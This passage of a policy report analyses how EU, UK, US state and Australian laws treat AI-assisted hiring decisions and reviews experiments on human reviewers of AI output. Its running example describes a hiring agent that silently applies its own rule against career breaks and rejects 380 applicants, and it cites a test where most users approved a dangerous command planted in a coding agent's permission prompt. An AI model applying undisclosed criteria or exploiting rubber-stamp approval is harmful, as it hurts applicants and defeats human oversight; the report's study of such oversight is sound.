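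Ministers can also make regulations that specify when human involvement is or is not meaningful. Those regulations could settle whether bulk approval counts as meaningful involvement. For now, organisations have to rely on guidance, and the ICO opened a consultation on an updated version on 31 March 2026.

### "Replace or substantially replace" in California

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) writes California's rules under the state's consumer privacy act. Businesses that use ADM for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

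The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the definition in *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025). The regulations cover technology that applies computation to personal information in order to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces it when it "uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement". For human involvement to exist, the reviewer must:

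- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If a person takes part in a process but misses one of these conditions, the process legally has no human involvement, so the definition is wider than "without human involvement" suggests. In *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, an analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Francis and Gluck (2025) find the bar for reviewers relatively high. They also write that the rules apply only where the human role is "essentially removed or rudimentary". That description slightly understates the conditions, because a reviewer who reads every score but does not know how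 to interpret the scores has more than a rudimentary role and still does not meet the legal standard for human involvement.

Earlier drafts were much broader. In 2023 the agency proposed to cover any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part", according to the National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November*. By November 2024 it had narrowed this to technology that would "substantially facilitate" a decision, meaning that a person used its output as "a key factor". The CPPA's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024) gives the example of a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor in a significant decision.

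That draft also tried to separate ordinary office software from ADM. A manager who adds up colleagues' evaluation scores in a spreadsheet and then picks whom to promote would not be using ADM, but a business would be if it used the same spreadsheet to work out what its best managers have in common and then promoted the junior employees who resemble them. The example is helpful for agents because the distinction depends on where the judgement comes from, not on how sophisticated the software is.

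In May 2025 the CPPA replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace" in its definition. It later explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) that it wanted to focus on a higher-risk use of the technology, simplify compliance and bring the rules closer to those elsewhere. It added that it might revisit the definition.

The change excluded cases in which a person reviews the output properly but still relies on it. Suppose the recruiter had understood the agent's criteria, opened all 400 CVs and then used the ranking as the main reason for choosing 20 people. The 2024 draft would have covered this decision because the ranking was a key factor, but the final regulations do not because the recruiter meets all three conditions. The final regulations still cover a recruiter who approves a list without analysing it.

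The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objected to the narrower definition. It argued that people tend to rely too much on automated systems, so a law should also cover tools that assist them (EPIC 2025). Other critics feared that businesses would declare themselves exempt by adding a token reviewer. In *FSOR Appendix B*, the CPPA answered that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage" and that analysing an output includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. This requirement addresses the reviewer who has ten seconds per file, but it does not help an applicant whose reviewer spent ten minutes on the file and was misled by a confidently worded summary. That part of EPIC's objection is harder to answer.

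Some businesses wanted the agency to ask only whether reviewers had the knowledge to analyse outputs when appropriate, instead of "mandating review of each individual result". The agency kept its wording, but noted that reviewers do not have to analyse "all" information. It also refused to exempt "search term software", which recruiters use to narrow a pool of candidates by keyword. If a business used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement, the rules would apply. By the same reasoning, an employer could not exempt an AI agent's candidate filter by calling it a search.

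Even where the rules apply, they may entitle a rejected job applicant mostly to information. People can normally opt out of ADM, but Francis and Gluck describe an exception for hiring if the employer uses the technology solely to assess ability to do the job and it does not unlawfully discriminate. Another exception applies if the applicant can appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The employer must still give notice before using the technology and, on request, explain its logic and the role of any human in the outcome.

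### Opt-outs in other US states

Many other states' privacy laws let people opt out of profiling used for important decisions, such as those on loans, housing and jobs. These laws usually refer to profiling "in furtherance of" a decision, and the words that follow that phrase matter a great deal.

Virginia's law refers to "decisions that produce legal or similarly significant effects". It does not require the decision to be automated, so a person's final signature does not obviously remove the right to opt out. Connecticut's law originally covered only "solely automated decisions", but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 dropped "solely" and extended the right to "any automated decision" with a significant effect. A person's involvement therefore no longer settles whether the right applies, but it is still arguable whether a decision is automated when an agent proposes it and a person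 approves it.

Colorado's privacy rules have a middle category for decisions with limited human review, which other laws treat as either automated or not. A business can refuse an opt-out if a person meaningfully considers the data or the output and has the authority to change or influence the outcome. If a person reviews the process with less engagement than that, the opt-out still applies.

Most of these laws do not protect people as job applicants, so outside California they usually would not cover the hiring example, whatever the recruiter did. They matter more to someone looking for a flat. If a landlord's AI agent rejects 80 of 100 prospective tenants and the landlord approves the list, a tenant in Virginia has a better argument for the right to opt out than a tenant in a state where that right still applies only to solely automated decisions.

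### What regulators have written about agents

The clearest official answer on agents and human involvement is a short reply from the CPPA to a commenter, who said its definition could cover "emerging agentic AI systems that automate routine business functions" and asked for lighter treatment. The CPPA replied that the rules apply to the extent that a business uses such tools as ADM to make a significant decision. The rules therefore cover an agent when it rejects job applicants without proper human review, but not when it books the recruiter's train tickets. This is sensible, although the agency did not explain how to assess a review that comes after dozens of steps.

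The ICO has listed more automated decision-making among the new risks of agentic AI, because agents can quickly take over more complex tasks. The AEPD advises looking at individual actions, especially those that are hard to reverse, which gives employers a more practical starting point. In the hiring example, this means looking at the moment before the agent sends the refusals.

Neither regulator has settled whether one person can meaningfully approve hundreds of outcomes at once. European data protection authorities plan an enforcement action on recruitment in 2027, which may help answer this. Bulk approval would be a good subject for it, because investigators should be able to tell from employers' logs how many files reviewers opened.

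### The recruiter's 380 refusals

The employer's best argument is that choosing 20 people from 400 was a single comparative decision, and that the recruiter made it. The recruiter read the summaries of the people at the top, changed their order and could have rejected the whole list. On this view, the other applications failed automatically only in the everyday sense, because the 20 places were full. A manager working without software might also stop reading after finding 20 good candidates, and no data protection authority would call that automated decision-making.

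The comparison with the manager does not fully hold. A manager who stops reading treats the remaining applicants unfairly by not assessing them, but the agent did assess them and judged them unsuitable, without any person taking part. The wording of the laws also favours looking at each applicant separately. Article 22 refers to a decision's effects on "him or her", and the UK Act defines a significant decision "in relation to a data subject". The warehouse manager whose application the agent set aside can fairly say that the recruiter worked on 20 other people's summaries but was not involved in the decision on this application.

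The employer would point to the example in the EU guidelines in which software in effect makes a recommendation. If a person reviews the recommendation and takes other factors into account, the decision is not solely automated. The recruiter had the authority to change the agent's list and did change it, but considered none of the relevant data about the 380 and took no other factors into account for them. A regulator would probably treat those refusals as solely automated.

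The result in the UK is likely to be the same, with less at stake. The employer could argue that "meaningful" is a flexible word and that approving a shortlist is how recruitment normally works. The applicants would answer that profiling determined almost the entire outcome. If no sensitive data is involved, the employer could sensibly accept that the refusals are automated, tell applicants so, and have a person reconsider the application of anyone who asks.

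California's three conditions leave the employer less room. The recruiter had the necessary authority, but may not have known that the agent penalised career breaks, in which case it is doubtful that the recruiter could interpret the output. Approving 380 refusals in one click is also hard to describe as analysis. The employer could argue that the output was one ranked list, that the recruiter analysed it, and that the CPPA does not expect anyone to review "all" information, but this argument would be stronger if the recruiter had at least scanned the reasons for each refusal.

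The case is harder to decide if the recruiter reads all 90 summaries. The 310 people whom the agent set aside would be in the same position as before, but the other 70 would have had some human attention. Still, it would be an odd check if the recruiter had only the agent's own account of an applicant to test the agent's conclusion against. Under both the EU guidelines and the Californian conditions, a reviewer should consider relevant information beyond the output. For a job application, that probably means having the CV at hand and opening it when the summary leaves doubts.

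None of these laws requires a person to check every step. Nor would this be desirable for an agent that takes 50 steps, because a recruiter who has to confirm 50 prompts will soon confirm them without reading. A single review at the end can be enough if it lets the recruiter undo what the agent did earlier. A final screen that shows all 400 applicants, with the reason for each refusal and a link to the CV, makes that possible. A screen with 20 names and a button marked "send 380 refusals" does not, even if the recruiter could technically go back and search the files.

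If a court in the EU treats the agent's filter as a decision in its own right, as the CJEU did with SCHUFA's score, even a thorough later review may come too late. The employer would then need a person to take part in the filtering itself. UK courts do not have to follow that judgment, which came after the UK left the EU.

The safest reading of the three texts is therefore that someone must consider each rejected person before the refusal goes out, and must see enough of the file to be able to disagree. At two minutes per person, the 380 refusals would take 12 hours and 40 minutes. That is a lot of time for an employer who bought the agent to save time, but it is not unreasonable for decisions about who gets a job.

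Quicker forms of oversight could do more good and still not take a decision outside the rules. The recruiter could check a random sample of 40 rejected applications, which might well reveal the rule against career breaks, but the other 340 people would get no review. Approving the criteria before the agent applied them would be quicker still, but California requires the reviewer to analyse the technology's output, which would not yet exist. In the EU, the Italian regulator was not persuaded by Foodinho's argument that employees had set its system's parameters. An employer would still be wise to check the criteria, but should not expect this to make the refusals human decisions.

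## What experiments show about people who review AI output

Having a person spend two minutes on each rejected applicant helps only if that person can tell when an agent's output is wrong. The replacement tests largely rest on the assumption that people can do this.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents and found that they rarely cited evidence for human oversight. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and the most demanding required "meaningful" oversight. Green thought all three approaches were likely to fail. A rule against solely automated decisions encourages rubber-stamping, and officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London, for example, overestimated the accuracy of a face recognition system threefold,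 while American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. Explanations of how a tool works did not reliably help either, and sometimes made people trust a wrong answer more.

He also argued that a human reviewer makes a bad tool look safe and shifts the blame from the agency that adopted it to the official who reviews its output. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to submit it for public approval, before they use the tool.

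Green's evidence came mostly from risk scores and similar predictions. Later studies add hiring, text written by language models, and agents that ask for approval dozens of times. They also help separate three problems that are often all called automation bias: reviewers follow the recommendation, they cannot see what the system left out, and they stop checking as the volume grows. Training a recruiter to be sceptical might reduce the first problem, but the recruiter still won't see applications that the system left out.

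### Following the recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Participants who rejected the fifth therefore had to pick either both White candidates and one of the other two, or one White candidate and both of the others.

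All participants did the first round without AI. In later rounds, they saw recommendations that the researchers had deliberately biased and presented as coming from an AI system. The moderate level of bias matched the bias that three real language models had shown with similar CVs, and the severe level favoured one group every time.

For high-status jobs, participants without AI chose a White majority 49% of the time. This rose to 75% when the AI's recommendations were moderately biased towards White candidates, which almost exactly matched the rate in the recommendations. It rose to 90% when that bias was severe, and fell to 9% when the recommendations were severely biased against White candidates. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference, and even people who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions.

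The experiment shows how discrimination can get past a reviewer. Each choice looks defensible on its own, and the pattern appears only across many choices. The candidates were equally good, however, so following the tool's recommendation was a reasonable way to break a tie. The experiment does not show that people will pick a bad candidate over a good one because software recommends it.

Most of these participants had little or no hiring experience. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. The professionals were equally likely to follow either one, so their review did not make up for the difference between the tools. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission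 unit that ran the study, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

### What the reviewer cannot see

Participants in Wilson's study could read every CV, so the study did not test the effects of omissions. The recruiter in the hiring example had only 20 summaries and a button. There is much less evidence on people in that position, and most of it is indirect.

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), six human resources professionals compared pairs of model-written summaries without seeing the CV. Both summaries in a pair described the same candidate but differed in one characteristic, such as whether they included figures. The professionals generally had distinct preferences. Six people is a tiny sample, and they were judging summaries instead of deciding whom to interview. Still, a recruiter who has only the summary cannot tell whether figures are missing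 because the applicant achieved little or because the model dropped them.

A test with a model as the reader found a weaker effect. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examined assistants that store a user's preference for short answers and then leave out information the user needs. A second model, playing a non-expert user, made a plan using only the assistant's reply. The share of harmful plans rose from 20% to 23% under one version of the stored preference and did not clearly rise under the others. The second model could often fill the gaps from general knowledge. A recruiter could not rely on that much, since general knowledge doesn't explain why a particular applicant took two years off work. The paper leaves open how the omissions would affect human readers.

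Better evidence comes from recruiters who could look beyond the list. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, a matching program, which is an older kind of recommender and not an agent, suggested 100 candidates. Recruiters could use or skip the list, and could always search the full database of more than 180,000 CVs. The researchers divided women's selection rate by men's, so 1 means parity.

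| Group of candidates | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The program's top suggestions | 0.70 |
| Contacted from the suggested list | 0.79 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Found by searching after looking at the list | 0.88 |

The recruiters corrected part of the skew by reviewing the list, and more of it by searching outside the list. This is evidence that human review can work. The recruiters also put in a lot of effort, opening about 24 CVs per vacancy on average and contacting 23 people.

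These results call for caution because recruiters chose when to use the list, so the vacancies in each group may have differed, and because one of the two researchers works at Jobindex. The ratio also measures gender balance, not whether the best people got a call. But the gap between 0.79 and 0.88 is consistent with the fact that someone restricted to a list can only choose among the people on it. In the hiring example, access to the 380 applications that the recruiter never saw probably matters more than a closer reading of the 20 summaries.

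### Attention over many approvals

Agents may ask for permission again and again, a problem that a single score does not pose. The best figures on this come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requested actions are probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully users read the prompts.

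Anthropic had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

The company was announcing that this checker would replace manual approval by default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Even if people working on their own projects rejected the command three times as often, most would still have approved it.

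The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than mistakes, but users see a plan before the work starts and are asked what they think of it. In the hiring example, the nearest equivalent is a screen that shows the selection criteria before the agent applies them. A recruiter is more likely to object to a rule against career breaks on that screen than at the fortieth permission request, although approving the criteria may not satisfy the law on its own.

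Experienced users also supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the coding agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. People who approve less may be watching more, or at least stepping in at better moments, which a count of approvals would miss. However, stepping in works best when mistakes are reversible, and mistakes in code are generally easier to reverse than a mistaken refusal letter.

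### When reviewers do correct the system

People sometimes outperform the software they review. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Green himself mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

Reviewers catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, with the source table on the same screen. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A recruiter with the CV open should likewise find it easier to notice a wrong date than to notice that the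 agent has misunderstood what counts as logistics experience.

People who were sceptical of AI were also more accurate because they let fewer errors through, while a bonus for the top performers made no difference. In the researchers' statistical model, people who spent longer on the task were more accurate, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. More time probably helps people who know what to look for.

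The evidence on training is mixed. In Wilson's study, taking a test of unconscious bias before screening appeared to shift choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers with cases that the organisers know the system got wrong, and adds that where the employer measures throughput, overriding the system must not harm a reviewer's career. This advice seems sensible for a recruiter whose manager bought the agent to save time.

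Another idea is to flag only the doubtful cases. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare hiding a model's uncertain predictions from the reviewer with showing them under a yellow warning. They prefer the warning on legal grounds but are unsure whether it improves decisions. The warning would also not help an applicant whom the agent confidently rejected.

In the Danish figures, recruiters who looked at the recommended list and then searched did better on gender balance than those who ignored the list. This does not support the idea that reviewers do better when they form their own view before seeing a recommendation, though a randomised comparison could still come out differently. Perhaps the order matters less than having another source to consult.

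### What an override rate can prove

An override rate is the share of a system's results that the reviewer changes. It is attractive evidence because any employer can take it from a log. Green notes that European and British guidance treats constant agreement with a tool as a warning sign that decisions are really automated. The trouble is that the rate combines three unknowns. If *e* is the share of results that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of sound results that the reviewer wrongly changes, then

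override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a reviewer changes 8 of 400 results, a rate of 2%. The agent may have made 8 mistakes and the reviewer caught them all. It may have made 80 and the reviewer missed 72. Or it may have made none, and the reviewer changed 8 correct results to wrong ones. A careful reviewer of a good agent and a careless reviewer of a bad one can therefore both have a low rate of changes.

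In Beck's experiment, half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and this extra work led them to make fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% for the other group, but the gap disappeared in the fuller statistical model. A higher override rate therefore did not indicate more accurate reviewing in this experiment.

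A high override rate doesn't show that human review works either. The professionals in the Commission's study followed the AI's advice in only 55% of cases, and the EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that they "largely ignored AI advice", but discrimination persisted. A legal minimum for overrides would be worse, because a recruiter could meet it by reversing a few refusals at random or by favouring applicants who seemed familiar.

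A test based on the reviewer's authority does not depend on these statistics, but it is very easy to meet. All 1,053 of Anthropic's testers could have refused the dangerous command, and 910 did not refuse it. A reviewer needs authority for a review to be meaningful, but having that authority is poor evidence that a review took place.

Planting errors is more informative because it measures *d* directly. Walter (2023) argued in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW that regulators should not rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm. An employer could run such a test by adding ten fictitious applications that meet every advertised requirement, marking them for refusal, and counting how many of those refusals the recruiter overturns.

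This works only for clear mistakes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) uses fairness in hiring to show that it is hard to establish undue influence on a reviewer when nobody knows what the unbiased outcome would have been. Two competent recruiters may disagree about the 20th and 21st candidates on a shortlist without either being wrong. For such cases, a second person could review some of the same files without seeing the first reviewer's decision. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes questions for organisations about using more than one reviewer and logging overrides.

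In the hiring example, the recruiter overrode none of the 380 refusals. That should not decide the case, because overriding none would be right if the agent had judged everyone correctly. The log also shows that the recruiter opened none of the 380 files, which is more damaging. Reversing ten refusals at random would not have changed that.

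## Laws that cover tools which only influence a decision

If a recruiter opens every file, the employer probably falls outside a replacement test, even if the agent's ranking drove most of the choices. An influence test can still cover that employer. Colorado's is the most detailed and takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York City, California, Illinois and Australia have shorter texts that partly overlap with it.

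### Colorado's two definitions

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed on 14 May 2026, begins by defining automated decision-making technology very broadly, as any technology that processes personal data and computes an output that people use "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Outputs include predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings, scores and "other information". That last category includes free text, so a paragraph about an applicant counts as an output.

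Nearly all the duties apply to a narrower class, which the act calls covered technology. This is technology that someone uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a home or a loan. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning one large enough to matter. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering how" someone decides. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

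Colorado's act suits a general-purpose agent rather well because, as in California, coverage depends on what the employer does with the agent. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the act applies to organisations of any size and to nonprofits, while California's privacy regulations apply only to businesses above certain thresholds.

In the hiring example, the agent classified 310 people as unsuitable, which limited the recruiter's choice to the other 90. It then ranked the top 20, which led to refusals for the remaining 70. Both steps look like material influence on an ordinary reading. Drafting the refusal letters does not, because the act treats communicating decisions as a routine process, like scheduling. The selection criteria are hard to classify, as they are under the GDPR, because they do not concern any individual until the agent applies them.

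### The 2024 act and why Colorado repealed it

Colorado had already passed an influence test in 2024, in an act that never took effect. It covered any AI system that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision". The threshold for "substantial" was low. A factor qualified if an AI system generated it, it assisted in the decision and it was "capable of altering the outcome". The 2026 act requires that the output actually affect the outcome. A ranking that the recruiter read but did not follow would have met the old test more easily than the new one.

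The 2024 act also imposed much heavier duties than its replacement. The new act drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the mandatory risk-management programmes, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026). Businesses had objected to the cost of these duties, and the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports fears that technology companies would avoid the state. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* describes failed attempts to amend the 2024 act in 2025, after which a working group drafted the framework for its replacement.

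The Colorado act also came under federal pressure. Holland & Knight (2026) recount that a presidential executive order of December 2025 singled it out as excessive regulation. In April 2026 a large AI developer challenged the act in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) identifies the developer as xAI and warns that the case could still delay the new act. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a court order of 27 April blocked enforcement of the 2024 act about two months before it was due to start.

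None of this is good evidence that influence tests are unworkable. The complaints were largely about costs and duties, and the working group kept an influence test in its proposed replacement for the 2024 act. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explains that the group did replace the act's broad definition of an AI system, which resembled the EU's, with terms from data privacy law.

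### Exclusions for chat assistants and summaries

A general-purpose assistant may fall outside the act, which excludes technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to give them information, answer questions or generate other content. The exclusion applies only if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision, and if an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in such a decision. The hiring agent fails the first condition because the employer intended it for hiring.

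The act's wording makes it difficult for the employer to argue that "intended" refers to the seller's intentions, even though it is sellers who advertise and market. The act refers to intention "by a person" without limiting who that is, and another section keeps deployers liable for uses that the developer never intended. A recruiter who pastes 400 CVs into a chat assistant whose terms forbid such use would therefore still bring the employer under the act, and the employer might not know that it owed anyone a notice.

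The seller gets more protection. A developer has to supply documentation only for uses that it marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the technology for. If the agent's seller prohibits its use for hiring, the seller doesn't have to tell the employer how the agent fails at hiring. The employer has to describe the data behind a decision only to the extent that the developer has given it that information. This limit matters little to the 380 applicants, since the employer supplied their applications itself. It would matter more if the agent had also looked them up online, because the employer might be unable to say what the agent found.

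The act's treatment of summaries is harder to work out. The act excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The hiring agent falls outside this exclusion because it also filtered and ranked. The exclusion matters for a more cautious employer, whose agent summarises all 400 applications and leaves the selection to the recruiter.

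A second provision makes it less clear that this employer is outside the act. Under it, using the technology to summarise information for human review is not a consequential decision if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction "or other inference" that materially influences the result. This condition would be pointless if the act already excluded every summarising tool, so it must cover some summaries, presumably those that go beyond the facts.

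The attorney general's draft rules define an "other inference" as "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion". Under this definition, "limited relevant experience" is an inference, but "six years in warehouses" is not. The draft also repeats that the act does not cover tools used solely to summarise, without explaining whether it covers a tool whose summary contains an opinion. The sensible answer is that a tool that characterises people is doing more than summarising.

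The Colorado definition has a gap, because a purely factual summary can still do harm. Suppose the agent lists the warehouse manager's employers and dates correctly but leaves out that one job involved running a supermarket chain's warehouse. Every remaining statement is objective, so the summary contains no inference and probably falls outside the act, even if the manager missed out on an interview because of the omission. Even if the agent made an inference when it judged the detail irrelevant, that inference was about a sentence in a CV, and the act is concerned with conclusions about people.

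### What the employer owes applicants

The employer must notify applicants before using covered technology on them, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of refusing an applicant, the employer must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and explain how to get more information. The applicant can then have inaccurate data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

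Under Colorado's act, the reviewer must have training, the authority to override the decision and access to the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". These conditions are about as strict as California's for human involvement, but Colorado's act offers review mainly as a remedy after an adverse decision. In California, adequate review before the decision takes a business outside the privacy regulations.

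The duty to explain a refusal may help the 380 applicants most. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require employers to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Citing internal standards or policies would not be specific enough. If a reason was an inference, the employer would have to identify it and the data behind it. An employer that never saw the agent's criteria could not write this explanation, so it would have to find out about the rule against career breaks, and might well drop it.

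Enforcement is modest. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the business broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Applicants cannot sue under the act, but they can still bring claims under discrimination law. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the attorney general's department's first year of work on the act, assuming it would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

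### The attorney general's draft rules

How much the act covers depends heavily on the meaning of "de minimis", which the statute does not define. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law asked for comments on two readings in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under the broad reading of the act, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the narrow reading, a factor is de minimis whenever it is "not a substantial factor", and it may meet that test if independent information played a "significantly larger role".

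If an agent's score accounts for a fifth of a hiring decision and an interview for the rest, the broad reading covers the score and the narrow one probably does not. The broad reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, since a factor can be well above trivial and still not be substantial. Business groups wanted the law to cover less. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) complained that "non-de minimis factor" was a much lower threshold than California's "replace or substantially replace".

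The department's revised draft, published on 6 October, adopts the narrow reading, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a letter for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The draft thus brings back "substantial factor" as a more demanding test, a few months after the legislature repealed it. The final rules are due by 1 January.

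In the August notice, both readings came with the same presumption. An output presumptively has material influence if it:

- narrows the options, sets a threshold, or ranks, scores, classifies or otherwise draws a conclusion about the person
- reached the decision-maker, or screened the data that reached the decision-maker
- is consistent with the outcome.

The words about screening fit the 310 applications very well. The recruiter never saw the agent's assessments of those people, but the assessments determined what the recruiter saw. Crenshaw, describing the October draft, mentions only output that the decision-maker reviewed. If the final rules leave out screening, an employer could defeat the presumption by having the agent hide more from its recruiters.

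The two readings differ on how an employer can rebut the presumption. Under the broad reading, evidence that the decision-maker "did not view" the output would count. This is reasonable for a score that sat unread in a file, but it would also help an employer whose agent hid people from the decision-maker. The narrow reading does not include this option. The relevant evidence is that the decision-maker reviewed substantial other information, understood the subject and had the authority to decide. The employer in the hiring example cannot show this for any of the 380, so it loses on either reading.

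A recruiter who opens all 400 CVs but chooses mainly by the agent's ranking is a harder case, which California's privacy regulations don't cover. Under the narrow reading of Colorado's law, the ranking is still a substantial factor, but the recruiter's independent review is also evidence that it was not. If the attorney general accepts such evidence easily, the law will in practice cover little more than tools that replace human decision-making, even though it is written to cover tools that influence it.

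Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool still has to rebut the presumption, so he says the rule "penalizes accuracy". He is right that agreement is poor evidence of influence. But somebody has to bear the burden of proof, and the employer has the logs, while the applicant knows only that they were refused. A reviewer who did the work can show which files they opened, and keeping that record takes little effort.

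He also wants the department to exclude tools that apply fixed human criteria, such as a minimum grade. The August notice already let an employer point to "other previously documented and consistently applied" factors that settled the decision. The word "other" matters when an agent writes down its own rule, such as one against career breaks, and applies it consistently to everyone. That rule is still the agent's output, so it should not help the employer show that something else settled the decision.

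Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. EPIC testified at the hearing on 26 October that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

### Four other wordings

| Law | Operative words | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | output used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | yearly bias audit, public summary of its results, notice to candidates |
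| California, employment rules (October 2025) | a process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" | no unlawful discrimination, records kept for four years |
| Illinois, HB 3773 (January 2026) | artificial intelligence that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" | no such use, notice that the employer uses AI |
| Australia, Privacy Act (10 December 2026) | "a thing that is substantially and directly related to making" a decision | description in the privacy policy |

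New York City's rules narrowed the phrase used in its law. A tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The output must also be "simplified", such as a score, tag, ranking or recommendation. A free-text summary without a recommendation is therefore unlikely to count.

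The hiring agent meets this test because the employer relied on nothing else when it rejected the 310. Screening candidates is itself an employment decision under the law, so the law applies even though the recruiter approved the result later. But it does not cover an employer that gives the agent's score, an interview and a reference equal weight, even if the score decides every close case. The audit also doesn't fit agents well. It compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, but an agent that writes new criteria for every vacancy may behave quite differently from how it did when the auditor tested it.

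California's employment rules, which are part of the state's discrimination law and separate from its privacy regulations, have no such threshold. An agent that filters or summarises applications clearly "facilitates" a human decision, and the rules give screening CVs for particular terms as an example. This breadth does little harm to careful employers, because a claim also requires discrimination. A mother the agent rejected because of a career break might have a claim if screening out career breaks excluded more women than men and was not necessary for the job. The warehouse manager would not, because having worked for a supermarket is not a protected characteristic.

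Illinois has no test of influence. An employer violates the law if it uses AI with respect to recruitment or hiring and the effect is discriminatory. The definition of AI includes systems that generate "content", so it covers tools that write summaries. The duty to give notice is less well drafted. It requires notice to "an employee", but the uses it lists include recruitment, when the people affected do not yet work for the employer.

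Australia's wording may suit agents best. The other laws mostly regulate outputs, whereas the Australian duty covers a computer program that does a "thing" closely related to a decision. Closing an application or failing to forward it is easier to describe as a thing a program does than as an output. The filter and the ranking are substantially and directly related to the refusals. The summaries probably are too if the recruiter relies on them, but booking an interview room is not.

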